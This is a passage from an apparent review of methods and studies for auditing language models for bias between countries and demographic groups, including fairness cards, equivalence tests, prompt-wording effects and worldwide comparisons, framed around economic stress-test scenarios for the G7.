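The explanations in the answers were also inconsistent. The model sometimes gave a dislike of travelling as a reason to think someone was the manager and sometimes as a reason to think they were the assistant, so reading a few explanations would be a poor way to find out whether it favours one name.

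### What a fairness card requires

Vladimirova and colleagues want anyone who makes a fairness claim about a generative model to publish a card with eight fields. *Fairness Card* (2026) is the completed card for the Qwen audit. The table below compares its entries with those a developer of economic scenarios for the G7 countries might write.

| Field | Qwen audit | G7 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, March 2026 version, with no added safety filters | Model version and date, instructions, source of headlines, filter, portfolio formulas |
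| Intended use | Showing the effect of prompts; not hiring or credit decisions | Stress tests of a named portfolio; not pricing loans to a country |
| Harms covered | Stereotype words, demeaning words, uneven use of titles, refusals | Risk figures too high or too low for a country, one-sided accounts of who caused a crisis, refusals |
| Groups | Christian and Muslim men and women, stated in the prompt | Seven countries, and whether the economic figures change with the name |
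| Test procedure | 320 prompts in four families, two temperatures, five seeds, refusals kept in the data | All prompts and wordings, order of countries, temperature, number of runs, outputs refused or filtered per country |
| Metrics and decision rules | Word lists; flag the model if any group exceeds 5% for stereotype words in any family | Reference period, results per country and prompt family with intervals, equivalence margin fixed in advance |
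| Mitigations and trade-offs | No entry | Steps taken to reduce gaps, and their effect on accuracy |
| Monitoring | No entry | New audit after each model update, published beside the old one |

The Qwen card lacks the last two fields because Vladimirova and colleagues require fewer for academic studies than for commercial products. A bank's supplier would have to complete all eight.

The decision rule is probably the most useful entry. It applies to "any prompt family", and Qwen fails it because three of the four families exceed 5%. A developer who commits to such a rule in advance can't pass by reporting only the memos.

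For country scenarios, the families could include a forecast table, a news story about the crisis, a memo to a credit committee and a side-by-side ranking of all seven countries. A model that gives Italy and Canada similar numbers in the table might still describe Italy's banks as reckless in the news story.

Some of the entries for a card already exist for Soleimani's pipeline. In each of two runs with GPT models, 838 of 840 scenarios passed the filter, compared with 744 of 840 in a run with Llama. A card would break down by country the 96 Llama scenarios that did not pass, and name the model behind each gap. The gap in risk multiples was 0.25 to 0.33 with the GPT models and 0.70 to 0.80 with Llama, so a result for one model does not carry over to another.

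### What a card cannot do

A card lets readers spot flaws in the auditor's choices, but it does not fix them. The Qwen card includes the complete rule for detecting refusals, which counts any output containing "sorry" as a refusal. The audit recorded only two refusals in 3,200 outputs, and both were in stories, where a character may have apologised.

Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also manipulate a card. A company could try twenty prompt families and report only the four with the smallest gaps. The card would look complete, and every number in it could be true. Registering the prompts before the test or letting an outside auditor choose some of them would make this harder.

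A card also can't settle which groups or harms matter, or show whether a bank's use of the figures made anyone's loan more expensive. It may identify the model only for a short time. The Mistral model's name was "mistral-small-latest", which refers to whatever version the company currently offers, so a later auditor who uses the same name may test a different version.

### Wording and the direction of a bias

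Vladimirova and colleagues say that cards would be less urgent if large studies found that conclusions were stable across prompts. Other work from 2026 suggests that the direction of a bias is often stable but its size is not.

*BanglaBBQ* (2026) tested models for stereotypes in English and Bangla with three wordings of the same questions. GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English stayed positive, ranging from 0.26 to 0.48 across the wordings. The ranking of models was less stable. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although a software change between those runs may have contributed.

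*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that translating the prompts into Chinese never reversed a bias in any of three models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), six models answered moral dilemmas reworded in three ways. Adding demographic details about a person shifted the models' decisions against that person more often than in their favour in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording.

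Individual answers change more often than these patterns do, but only partly because of rewording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on the same statements in equivalent wordings. On average, 10.5% of answers changed at least once across three wordings, but 6.3% changed across three identical runs.

Rewording the prompts changes the size of a gap more than its direction, which weakens claims that rely on the gap being small. If an audit finds that a model rates Japan a few hundredths lower than Canada, the direction may well hold with other prompts, but the gap may not stay that small.

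### Ratings, rankings and a failed replication

Changing the format of the question may change the direction of a bias as well as its size. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help under names that suggested different races. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking several side by side.

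Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the applicants. The difference between races was about $36 when the requests were identical apart from the names, and $121 when their content also differed, which made the test less obvious.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field, they paired each of 12 applications or patient records with each of 40 names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases.

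The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They covered three minority groups and women, each in three fields and three formats.

### How much the null result rules out

Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their study could detect by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, so it could not reliably detect an effect as small as the disputed ranking penalty that Lukk reported, which was 0.067 of a position.

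The equivalence tests provide better evidence. The researchers set their margins at the sizes of Lukk's effects:

| Comparison of Black and White applicants in hiring | Difference | Largest difference consistent with the data | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.047 points | 0.084 points | 0.090 points |
| Rankings of four applicants | 0.008 positions | 0.052 positions | 0.067 positions |

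Both results pass, so the data rule out hiring differences as large as Lukk's. The ranking result needed 3,000 extra requests, which the researchers added after seeing that their first estimate was too imprecise. For rankings in lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could still exist there.

Black applicants' ratings were a little under 0.05 points higher in both hiring and lending, and both differences would have been significant without the correction. The advantage is in the same direction as Lukk's but about half the size.

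The yes-or-no hiring decisions gave an especially precise result. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2). This is good evidence that a small measured gap can reflect a gap that is truly small, at least for these models, applications and names. But names are a weak signal of race, and the study had only 12 cases per field and switched off step-by-step reasoning where it could.

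The failed replication does not refute Lukk's findings about aid requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's materials on their five models, both effects had the original direction, but the estimates were too imprecise to exclude zero. They also let models give applicants equal ranks, which Lukk's audit did not allow, so forced rankings may be part of the explanation.

A developer of country scenarios could run the same checks with little effort. For example, adding 0.1 to every Italian risk multiple would show whether the analysis can detect a difference of that size.

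### Order, obvious tests and an accidental confound

Vohra and Ravikiran also measured effects of the audit itself. In rankings of four different applications, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a position. Measured in standard deviations, this order effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The order effect is therefore comparable to the demographic effects but not clearly larger, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

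An order effect can easily be mistaken for a country effect. In an alphabetical list of the G7, Canada always comes first, so any advantage or penalty for the first position would look like a difference in how the model treats Canada. Shuffling the countries for every prompt prevents this.

Side-by-side tests can also produce a gap of zero that means very little. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model one application under four names, it ranked all four equally every time. It did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so the ties don't show how the model would treat applicants who differ in more realistic ways.

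When asked what the request was for, the models also described these tests as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for rankings in which the applications differed. But the answer depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose that purpose for 70% of the less obvious rankings and for 74% of control rankings with no difference in race or sex.

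A design mistake produced one apparent gap in hiring. With a reworded prompt, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, but that part of the study had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01. An auditor who tests only some countries on some prompts could make the same mistake, for instance by giving Japan more of the mild recessions.

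### Scores that improve when a model refuses

The formula for a bias score can also make a model look fair. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of possible answers instead of writing text. They asked the models to rate the average intelligence of residents at real locations from 0 to 9.9. The question is improper by design, and an unbiased model's ratings would show no pattern. They used the bias score

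B = correlation with infant mortality × average distance from the mean rating × (share of questions answered)².

A negative score means lower ratings for places with higher infant mortality, which the researchers used as a sign of poverty. In a test on 500 locations described only by their coordinates, the parts of the score were:

| Model and scale | Correlation | Average distance from mean | Share answered | B |
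|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.14, normal scale | −0.75 | 0.59 | 100% | −0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna, normal scale | −0.48 | 0.10 | 90% | −0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reversed scale | −0.49 | 0.14 | 39% | −0.01 |

GPT-6 Luna's score is close to zero mainly because the model rated almost every place near 5. Anyone using the raw ratings would see only tiny differences, but ranking places by them would still tend to put poorer places lower. Reversing the scale, so that 0 meant the highest intelligence, raised refusals from 10% to 61%. The score moved even closer to zero, but the correlation hardly changed.

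Risk multiples have a similar weakness. If a model gives every country nearly the same figure, the gap will be small even if one country's figure is always slightly worse. A user who ranks countries will see that order but not the size of the gap.

### Labels that rarely appear in ordinary text

Stating the group in the prompt can distort a measurement. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into fixed sentences, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics," and asked models to classify each one as negative, neutral or positive.

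When the label was "White", many models misread neutral or positive sentences as negative more often than average, and misread negative or neutral sentences as positive less often. The pattern appeared in three sets of sentences, both in models trained for the task and in models that only received instructions. Taken at face value, it would suggest a bias against White people similar to the one the same tests often showed against African Americans.

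Kohankhaki and colleagues think the more likely cause is markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a person is Black but seldom that a person is White, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, and models may handle unusual phrases badly. The labels "male" and "heterosexual" produced similar results, which fits this explanation. A direct test would require training a model on text that labels every group equally often, which the researchers have not done.

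The models were fairly small and mostly old, and the problem may be shrinking. Llama 2 13B's rate of misreading sentences as negative had an average spread of 21 percentage points between groups, compared with 2 points for the newer Llama 3 8B.

Country names could have a similar effect. An American newspaper can call the Federal Reserve "the central bank" but usually has to write "the Italian central bank" for Italy's, so "the American central bank" might be unusual wording for a prompt. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest including a version with no label, which for scenarios would mean giving the economic figures without a country name. The comparison is imperfect, because the model may still respond as if the figures came from a particular country.

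### When some group labels are missing

Audits of real people often lack information about some people's race or sex. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how much this changes an audit's recommendation. Each audit compared five training methods, including several meant to reduce group gaps, and recommended one. The models were simple predictors trained on US census data, not language models.

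Hiding some or all of the group labels from the training methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. That rate alone doesn't show that hiding labels did serious damage, because the recommendation changed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when Tomar kept all the labels and changed only the random seed. The seed also determined which census records entered the sample, so the 53.8% includes differences in data as well as in training.

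The recommendation changed more often than in ordinary reruns only when Tomar hid every label, and then it changed 60.2% of the time. Without labels, some methods produced identical models, so many of these changes were only from one name to another for the same model. Counting identical models as one reduced the rate to 43.7%.

Tomar hid the labels from the training methods but kept them for measuring the gaps. A real auditor with incomplete records could not do this, so the results do not show that missing labels are harmless. Because the results show that an audit's conclusion can be unstable even with complete data, Tomar recommends that auditors publish how often their conclusion changes in an ordinary rerun.

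Country scenarios rarely have missing labels, because the developer writes the country into the prompt, but the advice about reruns still applies. The worst-scoring group can be particularly unstable. In Tomar's reruns with complete data, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy changed in 58.4% of the baseline comparisons. A developer who names the riskiest country should therefore show how often it remains the riskiest across reruns. In Soleimani's study, Canada had the highest figures and Japan the lowest for both portfolios, in both the main run and the run with Llama. The economic projections in the prompts could explain that consistency.

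## Experiments that compare countries directly

Soleimani's comparison covers seven rich countries, and the prompt for each country contains that country's economic projections. Other researchers have designed experiments to find differences between countries. Some changed only the country in the prompt, and some covered nearly every country in the world.

### Investment-risk scores for ten countries

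In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to score how much investment risk a person can tolerate. They used four names for each of ten countries and 43 financial profiles for each name, or 172 profiles per country. Each profile listed features such as age, income in dollars and debts. The prompt included a scoring system that turns these features into a total between −14 and 28. Country and sex earn no points, so neither should affect the score.

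The researchers averaged each model's scores over profiles with low, middle and high risk tolerance:

| Model | Highest country | Lowest country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Indonesia, 14.80 | China, 14.36 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Indonesia, 11.96 | China, 10.94 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nigeria, 13.33 | Singapore, 12.89 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nigeria, 12.55 | Australia, 11.89 | 0.66 |
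| DeepSeek-V3 | Nigeria, 12.34 | Australia, 11.85 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nigeria, 12.39 | India, 11.87 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nigeria, 14.12 | India, 13.40 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small | Brazil, 14.34 | Australia, 13.58 | 0.76 |

No country ranks highest or lowest for every model, but Nigeria has the highest average in five of the eight, and Australia is lowest or second lowest in six. If the order were random, a given country would rarely come top five times. However, the eight results are not independent, because every model was tested on the same few names. If models respond unusually to just two or three of the Nigerian names, that could produce the same pattern.

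The paper gives no confidence intervals, but it reports results for men and women separately. If sex makes no difference, the differences between men and women from the same country give a rough estimate of the noise. By that estimate, if GPT-4o treated all ten countries identically, they would show an average gap of about 0.6 by chance, so the actual gap of 1.02 could also be due to chance. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap expected by chance is about 0.3, so the actual gap of 0.66, which comes mostly from Australia's low score, is harder to attribute to chance.

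An adviser who relied on these scores would steer Nigerian clients towards slightly riskier investments, which could help or hurt them. The recurring pattern is the opposite of a stereotype the researchers had noted, which links countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia with a lower appetite for risk. One possible explanation is that an income of $50,000 buys more in Nigeria than in Australia. But the scoring system uses fixed dollar amounts, so a model that adjusted for purchasing power would still be breaking the rules in its prompt.

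### What the averages over three scenarios can support

Averaging over the three levels of risk tolerance hides some differences. GPT-4o's average for Nigeria is fifth of the ten countries, just 0.05 points above the overall mean. But Nigeria had the highest score of any country for middle-risk profiles (0.48 above the mean) and the lowest for high-risk profiles (0.39 below it), and these deviations nearly cancel. Either could be due to chance, since the published figures imply only about 40 middle-risk and 52 high-risk profiles per country. China's average, by contrast, is low because GPT-4o scored China below the mean at all three levels.

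Averaging over models would hide differences in the same way. A bank normally uses one model, so a Chinese client of a bank that uses GPT-4o benefits little from Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring Chinese profiles above average.

The averages support the limited claim that the ten countries differed by about one point or less on a 42-point scale in each of these models. They don't support the researchers' statement that the small differences suggest "no systematic disadvantage to any particular country", because the study had no equivalence margin and the differences might be systematic within one model. In the abstract, the researchers claim nearly the opposite, that the models' inconsistency violates financial regulations. Gaps this small, reported without uncertainty intervals, are weak evidence for that claim too.

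A much larger error affected every country, so a comparison between countries would not reveal it. The target score for low-risk profiles was −5, but the models' averages were 7 to 13 points higher. GPT-4o mini gave these profiles an average of 7.65, which falls in the "moderate" band. The targets are near the middle of each band, so part of the error may be due to profiles that were not centred there.

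### Why a trend can reveal what a gap cannot

With more countries, an auditor can check whether the outputs change steadily with a variable such as income. The table below shows invented average risk scores from two models for eight countries, ordered by income. Each score has a standard error of 1.

| Country | Income per person | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 57 | 52 |
| B | $2,000 | 58 | 57 |
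| C | $4,000 | 55 | 50 |
| D | $8,000 | 56 | 56 |
| E | $16,000 | 53 | 58 |
| F | $32,000 | 52 | 51 |
| G | $48,000 | 50 | 55 |
| H | $64,000 | 51 | 53 |
| **Gap, all eight** | | **8** | **8** |
| **Gap, richest three** | | **2** | **4** |
| **Rank correlation with income** | | **−0.93** | **0.02** |

Both models have a gap of 8 across all eight countries, but only Model 1 gives poorer countries higher risk scores. A rank correlation as strong as Model 1's, in either direction, would occur by chance about twice in 1,000. The gap doesn't show this pattern because it doesn't depend on the order of the countries.

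An audit of only the three richest countries would be misleading, because Model 1 would look more even-handed than Model 2. In Model 1, each doubling of income lowers the score by about 1.25 points. The incomes of Countries F and H are only one doubling apart, so the trend would separate their scores by about as much as chance does. The incomes of Countries A and H are six doublings apart, so their scores differ by about 7.5 points. With all eight countries, the auditor can estimate the slope about eight times as precisely as with the richest three.

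Like F, G and H, the G7 countries can have a tiny gap between them even when the trend across the rest of the world is steep. This matters if the developer later adds Nigeria or Bangladesh and still cites the G7 audit, though it may not matter to someone who needs scenarios only for the G7.

Trend tests can miss a single country that the model treats badly, because one country far from the line may barely change its slope. Neighbouring countries often share a language, a history and similar news coverage, so 195 countries provide less evidence than 195 independent observations would. An auditor should choose the indicator before seeing the data, because trying many indicators carries the same risk of false alarms as testing many subgroups.

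### False news stories about 195 countries

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models write news articles about false claims. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had debunked and turned them into 440 templates, such as a request for an article saying that a vaccine developed in a given country causes infertility. They filled in the templates for 195 countries, using the country's name or one of its cities, politicians, celebrities, news agencies or religious groups. The dataset, GlobalLies, has every prompt in eight languages.

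For the worldwide comparison, Llama 3.3 70B answered up to 440 prompts per country in each language, 669,280 in all. The same model then classified each response as complying with the request or refusing it. On a set of responses that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 90% of the time.

In English, the model wrote the false article for 65.6% of the prompts about the United States, 65.9% for the United Kingdom, 82.0% for Yemen and 83.3% for Eswatini. The researchers compared these rates with the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy:

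| Prompt language | Correlation with HDI | p-value | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.42 | 0.000000001 | 55.7% | 74.9% |
| English | −0.35 | 0.0000005 | 63.4% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | −0.28 | 0.000006 | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Arabic | −0.20 | 0.004 | 70.9% | 84.3% |
| Igbo | −0.15 | 0.03 | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Nepali | −0.10 | 0.17 | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Urdu | −0.05 | 0.43 | 60.2% | 78.8% |
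| Farsi | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0% | 89.1% |

The trend in English is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. HDI accounts for about 12% of the variation between countries, and the fitted line falls by only about 5 percentage points from the least to the most developed country. The 20-point gap between the highest and lowest countries overstates the trend. If the true rate were 75% everywhere, the highest and lowest of 195 countries could differ by up to about 11 points by chance.

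There was no significant trend in Nepali, Urdu or Farsi. The 0% minimum in Farsi looks like a processing error, which may have distorted the Farsi correlation. An auditor who tested only Urdu would have missed the clear pattern in French and English.

The cause of the trend is also uncertain. In English, the model complied with 88% of templates that named a religious group but only 41% of those that named a public figure. If the model recognises American celebrities more often than Eswatini's, fame could explain some of the difference between the countries. Khan and colleagues treat HDI as a stand-in for how much a country appears in training data. Some of the "false" claims may also be true in certain countries. Two annotators found this in 2 of 50 sampled prompts, but the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 14%. If such claims are more common for poorer countries,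 they would exaggerate the trend.

The worldwide run used each prompt only once, but results from other models offer some support. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B also complied least often with prompts about North America. Their results differed more for other regions, with Gemma doing worse than Qwen on South America and parts of Africa.

### The same sentence about 228 countries and territories

Requests for news about different countries may deserve different answers. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, reduced this problem by writing sentences that contain all the evidence a model needs. In one sentence, a country publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible", whichever country the sentence names.

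The researchers inserted 228 countries and territories into about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks, which concerned diplomatic credibility, humanitarian conditions, breaches of international law, and the sentiment of a text. They ran 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions. For each sentence, the score is

s = Σ (weight of label × probability the model gives it),

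with higher weights for more favourable labels. They then subtracted the average score for all countries on that sentence and divided by the standard deviation across countries. A country's bias score is the mean of these results.

Western countries averaged 0.277, and countries in the Global South averaged −0.053. Sweden, Denmark and Norway had the highest scores, and North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) had the lowest. When the researchers divided countries into five groups by GDP, the richest group scored above average and the poorest below average on all four tasks.

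The difference between the West and the Global South is very consistent but not necessarily large in practice. A model could label every country "not credible" and still give Sweden a score of +2 on a sentence, if it gives "credible" a probability of 4% for Sweden and the average for all countries is 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reported effect size, Cohen's *d* of 1.94, doesn't establish a large practical difference either. It divides the difference by the spread between countries after averaging over thousands of sentences and settings, which removes most of the noise that a user would see in a single answer.

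The effect on labels appears to have been small for most countries but serious for a few. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, no country scored more than 0.004 above average, but North Korea scored 0.10 below average overall and 0.16 below average on diplomatic credibility.

The direction depended on the task. When models judged how serious a breach of international law was, they were harsher on the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and China, and more lenient on Ukraine and Taiwan. Israel averaged −0.427 on that task but +0.149 on the other three. Its average over all four tasks is therefore almost zero, which would make it look like one of the most neutrally treated countries in the study.

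The audit's controls are stronger than those in most comparisons of countries. The researchers averaged the results for each country before running significance tests, so the sample size was the number of countries rather than millions of near-repeats. They also compared bias scores from invented sentences with those from real text, and the correlations were mostly above 0.8. However, that comparison used politicians, parties, companies and news sources, not countries. The audit also covers only classification, and the researchers warn against applying its results to free text such as a written scenario.

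### Security Council votes as a reference

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, defined bias as a departure from each country's actual record rather than from equal treatment, which is a doubtful standard for countries that behave differently. They used 722 records from the United Nations Security Council and compared its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). They ran each of five tests three times on each of four models.

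The clearest reference comes from the voting test. A model acted as a country's representative and voted on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. The researchers compared its votes with the real ones. A vote in favour where the country had really voted against scored +1, the reverse scored −1, and errors that involved an abstention scored half a point. The totals were:

| Country | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small | Qwen3 30B |
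|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |

Every model portrayed the three Western members as more supportive than they were. For China, GPT-4o mini was far too negative, while the other three models were slightly too positive, so China's average of −2.5 over the four models does not reflect any single model's result. The totals also depend on the real votes, because a country that had voted in favour of everything could not score above zero, while one that often voted against could score well above it.

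The other references are weaker:

- **Opinion rankings.** Two tests asked which countries were less cooperative or contributed more, then compared the answers with rankings that the researchers had calculated from votes. China came first in six of the seven topic rankings, so on those topics a model could only match its position or place it lower. In three models, China ranked below its reference position on all seven topics.
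- **Imaginary vetoes.** The models had to say which member had vetoed a resolution that in reality had passed. They usually named Russia, although GPT-4o mini named the United States most often. Since no one had vetoed these resolutions, the researchers counted every accusation as bias. But the model had to name someone, and a country with a long record of opposition is a sensible guess.
- **Headlines.** The researchers measured whether neutral headlines were closer in meaning to headlines supporting or opposing a country. All four models leaned slightly towards France and against Russia, but the average differences were no larger than 0.04 on a scale of text similarity.

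Choi and colleagues conclude that models lean towards the Western members and against China and Russia. The voting test supports the lean towards Western members well, but the evidence for a lean against China comes largely from GPT-4o mini's votes and the opinion rankings. When the researchers repeated the voting and headline tests with ten elected members, including Japan, Ghana and Brazil, they found no comparable split. That evidence is thin, with only 19 to 31 votes per country.

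### Whose account of history a model prefers

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 109 disputed historical events involving the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union or China. For each event, each model read two national accounts without country labels, then chose one, called both equally correct, or rejected both.

On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account 81% of the time and the Chinese account 19%. The Russian model GigaChat-Max also chose the American account more often, by 71% to 14%. Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B were much more balanced, each rating both accounts equally correct in about 40% of cases.

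These percentages are less precise than they look because the dataset has only 14 events for this pair of countries, and each model answered three times per event. If the three answers for each event are nearly the same, the 95% interval around GPT-4o mini's 81% runs from about 50% to 95%. The study also doesn't establish which account is more accurate, so a preference could reflect the quality of the texts, some of which language models had drafted.

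Adding the correct country labels affected the models differently. GPT-4o mini still favoured the American account (71% to 21%), but GigaChat-Max switched to calling both equally correct in 62% of cases, so its original preference can't be explained simply by the name "USA". When the researchers swapped the labels, so that each account carried the other country's name, Llama 4 Maverick rejected both accounts 76% of the time. The swap is not a clean test of bias, because it is reasonable to reject a falsely attributed account.

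### The language of the prompt

An audit in English can also miss differences that appear in other languages. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to advise people on universities, cities to move to and travel destinations, scoring options out of 10 in six languages. The researchers adjusted for models giving higher scores in some languages, then compared each country's score in its own language with its average across all six.

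For GPT-4, using the local language raised scores by 0.52 points for China, 0.33 for South Korea and 0.27 for Germany, but by only 0.01 for the United States. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5 for most countries, including the United States, where it was 0.27 points. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise. A student who writes in Chinese may also be better suited to a Chinese university, which could justify part of the increase.

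Prompting in a country's own language does not always improve its scores. In the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, Chinese prompts did not improve China's scores and Russian prompts did not improve Russia's. The differences between countries were less than half as large in Chinese and Russian as in English, but had the same overall direction.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separated the effect of stating a person's country from the effect of the prompt language. Three models gave advice on personal dilemmas to people from ten countries. Stating the country had a large effect on the advice from all three. Switching to the local language moved Claude's advice towards putting the group first and Gemini's towards putting the individual first, but made no difference to GPT-5.4's.

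### Names instead of nationalities

Many systems receive a person's name but not their nationality. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from a bias test, replacing the nationalities with typical first names such as Santhosh and Hussein. A typical question in the original test is whether an Indian or an Iraqi family's home is hard to sell because it smells. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown".

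Their bias score is the error rate multiplied by how strongly the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype, where 0 means no lean and 1 means every wrong answer matches it:

| Model | Bias with nationality | Bias with name | Error rate with nationality | Error rate with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.006 | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.102 | 0.014 | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.035 | 17.8% | 11.6% |
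| Claude Haiku | 0.290 | 0.091 | 61.9% | 59.4% |

Bias fell in all six models but did not disappear. For Claude Haiku, the error rate barely changed, but the share of its guesses that matched the stereotype fell from 73% to 58%. Counting only errors would not have shown most of that improvement.

The standard deviations of these bias scores over three runs were small, at most 0.011. They don't measure how much the scores would vary with different questions, and the questions came from only 25 templates. The fall may also overstate how well hiding a nationality works, because many names are common in several countries and may not signal the intended one to a model. The result means that in audits of country scenarios, the size of a gap depends on whether the prompt states the country or hints at it.

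### What a country label carries with it

A country's name suggests many things besides nationality, and many of them vary together. Poorer countries tend to have less internet access, less English-language news coverage and greater economic risk. A correlation between a model's outputs and national income therefore doesn't show that the model reacts to income itself.

*From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) reports that models often described charts more pessimistically when the country was poor. For example, Gemini Flash treated steady urbanisation as stagnation for Burundi but as a good sign for Germany. This is only one example, and Gemini Flash's overall difference between income groups was not statistically significant. Reputation can also matter separately from income. North Korea, Gaza and Syria have the lowest scores in the entity-based audit, and they are known for war, sanctions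 or repression as well as poverty.

Models have less knowledge of some countries than of others. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) both found that accuracy tends to rise with a country's wealth and internet use. Khan and colleagues saw a related problem when they added a web search to check claims. The search often worked best in the language of the country concerned and was most accurate for the United States. A model with little knowledge of Eswatini may repeat a stereotype of the region or fail to detect a false claim of a kind it would detect about Britain.

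In an English prompt, the name of a French-speaking country also signals that much of the relevant news is in another language. The model may rarely have seen the names of that country's cities and politicians in English text.

Some countries really are more exposed to a given shock, for example because they have large foreign debts. It is hard to tell whether a higher score only reflects this exposure or is higher than the exposure justifies.

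Auditors can design tests that separate some of these influences. Elbouanani and colleagues put the decisive facts in the sentence so that the model did not have to infer them from the name. For economic scenarios, an auditor could give every country the same figures and change only the name. If scores still rise as income falls, the country's name is affecting them in a way that the stated facts do not justify. Comparing countries with similar incomes but different amounts of news coverage would help show whether the cause is wealth or familiarity.

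### Where the results agree, and where they do not

The best-supported pattern is that models often treat rich Western countries more favourably than poorer ones. Khan and colleagues found it in requests for false news stories. Elbouanani and colleagues found it for countries when the evidence in the text was held fixed. They also found it for companies, with Western companies scoring higher than those from the Global South on tasks including financial risk and product quality.

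The pattern does not always hold. Nigeria often received higher scores for risk tolerance than Australia, and Western powers did badly on breaches of international law. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), six models rated press freedom in 180 countries, and their ratings differed most from experts' scores for the freer countries.

Models do not always favour the country where their developer is based. Five of the six models in the press freedom study did, with Gemini rating the United States about 9.5 points higher than its general pattern would predict. But the Russian GigaChat-Max preferred American accounts of history to Soviet ones, by 64% in that pairing. The direction of a country difference therefore has to be measured for each model and task. A result from one of these studies is a reason to check another system for the same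 bias, but does not prove that the system has it.

Coverage is also uneven. The historical study includes no countries from the Global South, Nigeria is the only African country in the investment study, and the main Security Council tests cover five powers. Small countries such as Eswatini appear mainly in studies that cover most of the world. The worldwide comparisons by Khan and colleagues and Elbouanani and colleagues used only open-weight models, because running so many prompts through a commercial service is expensive. Their results therefore do not show how the commercial models that banks are likely to use treat the countries where the open models did worst.

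## Comparisons with recorded outcomes and human judgements

Different scores for two countries may reflect bias or a real difference in risk, and equal scores may be wrong if the true risks differ. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to compare the model's outputs with a reference from outside the model, such as recorded events or human judgements.

### When the true risks differ

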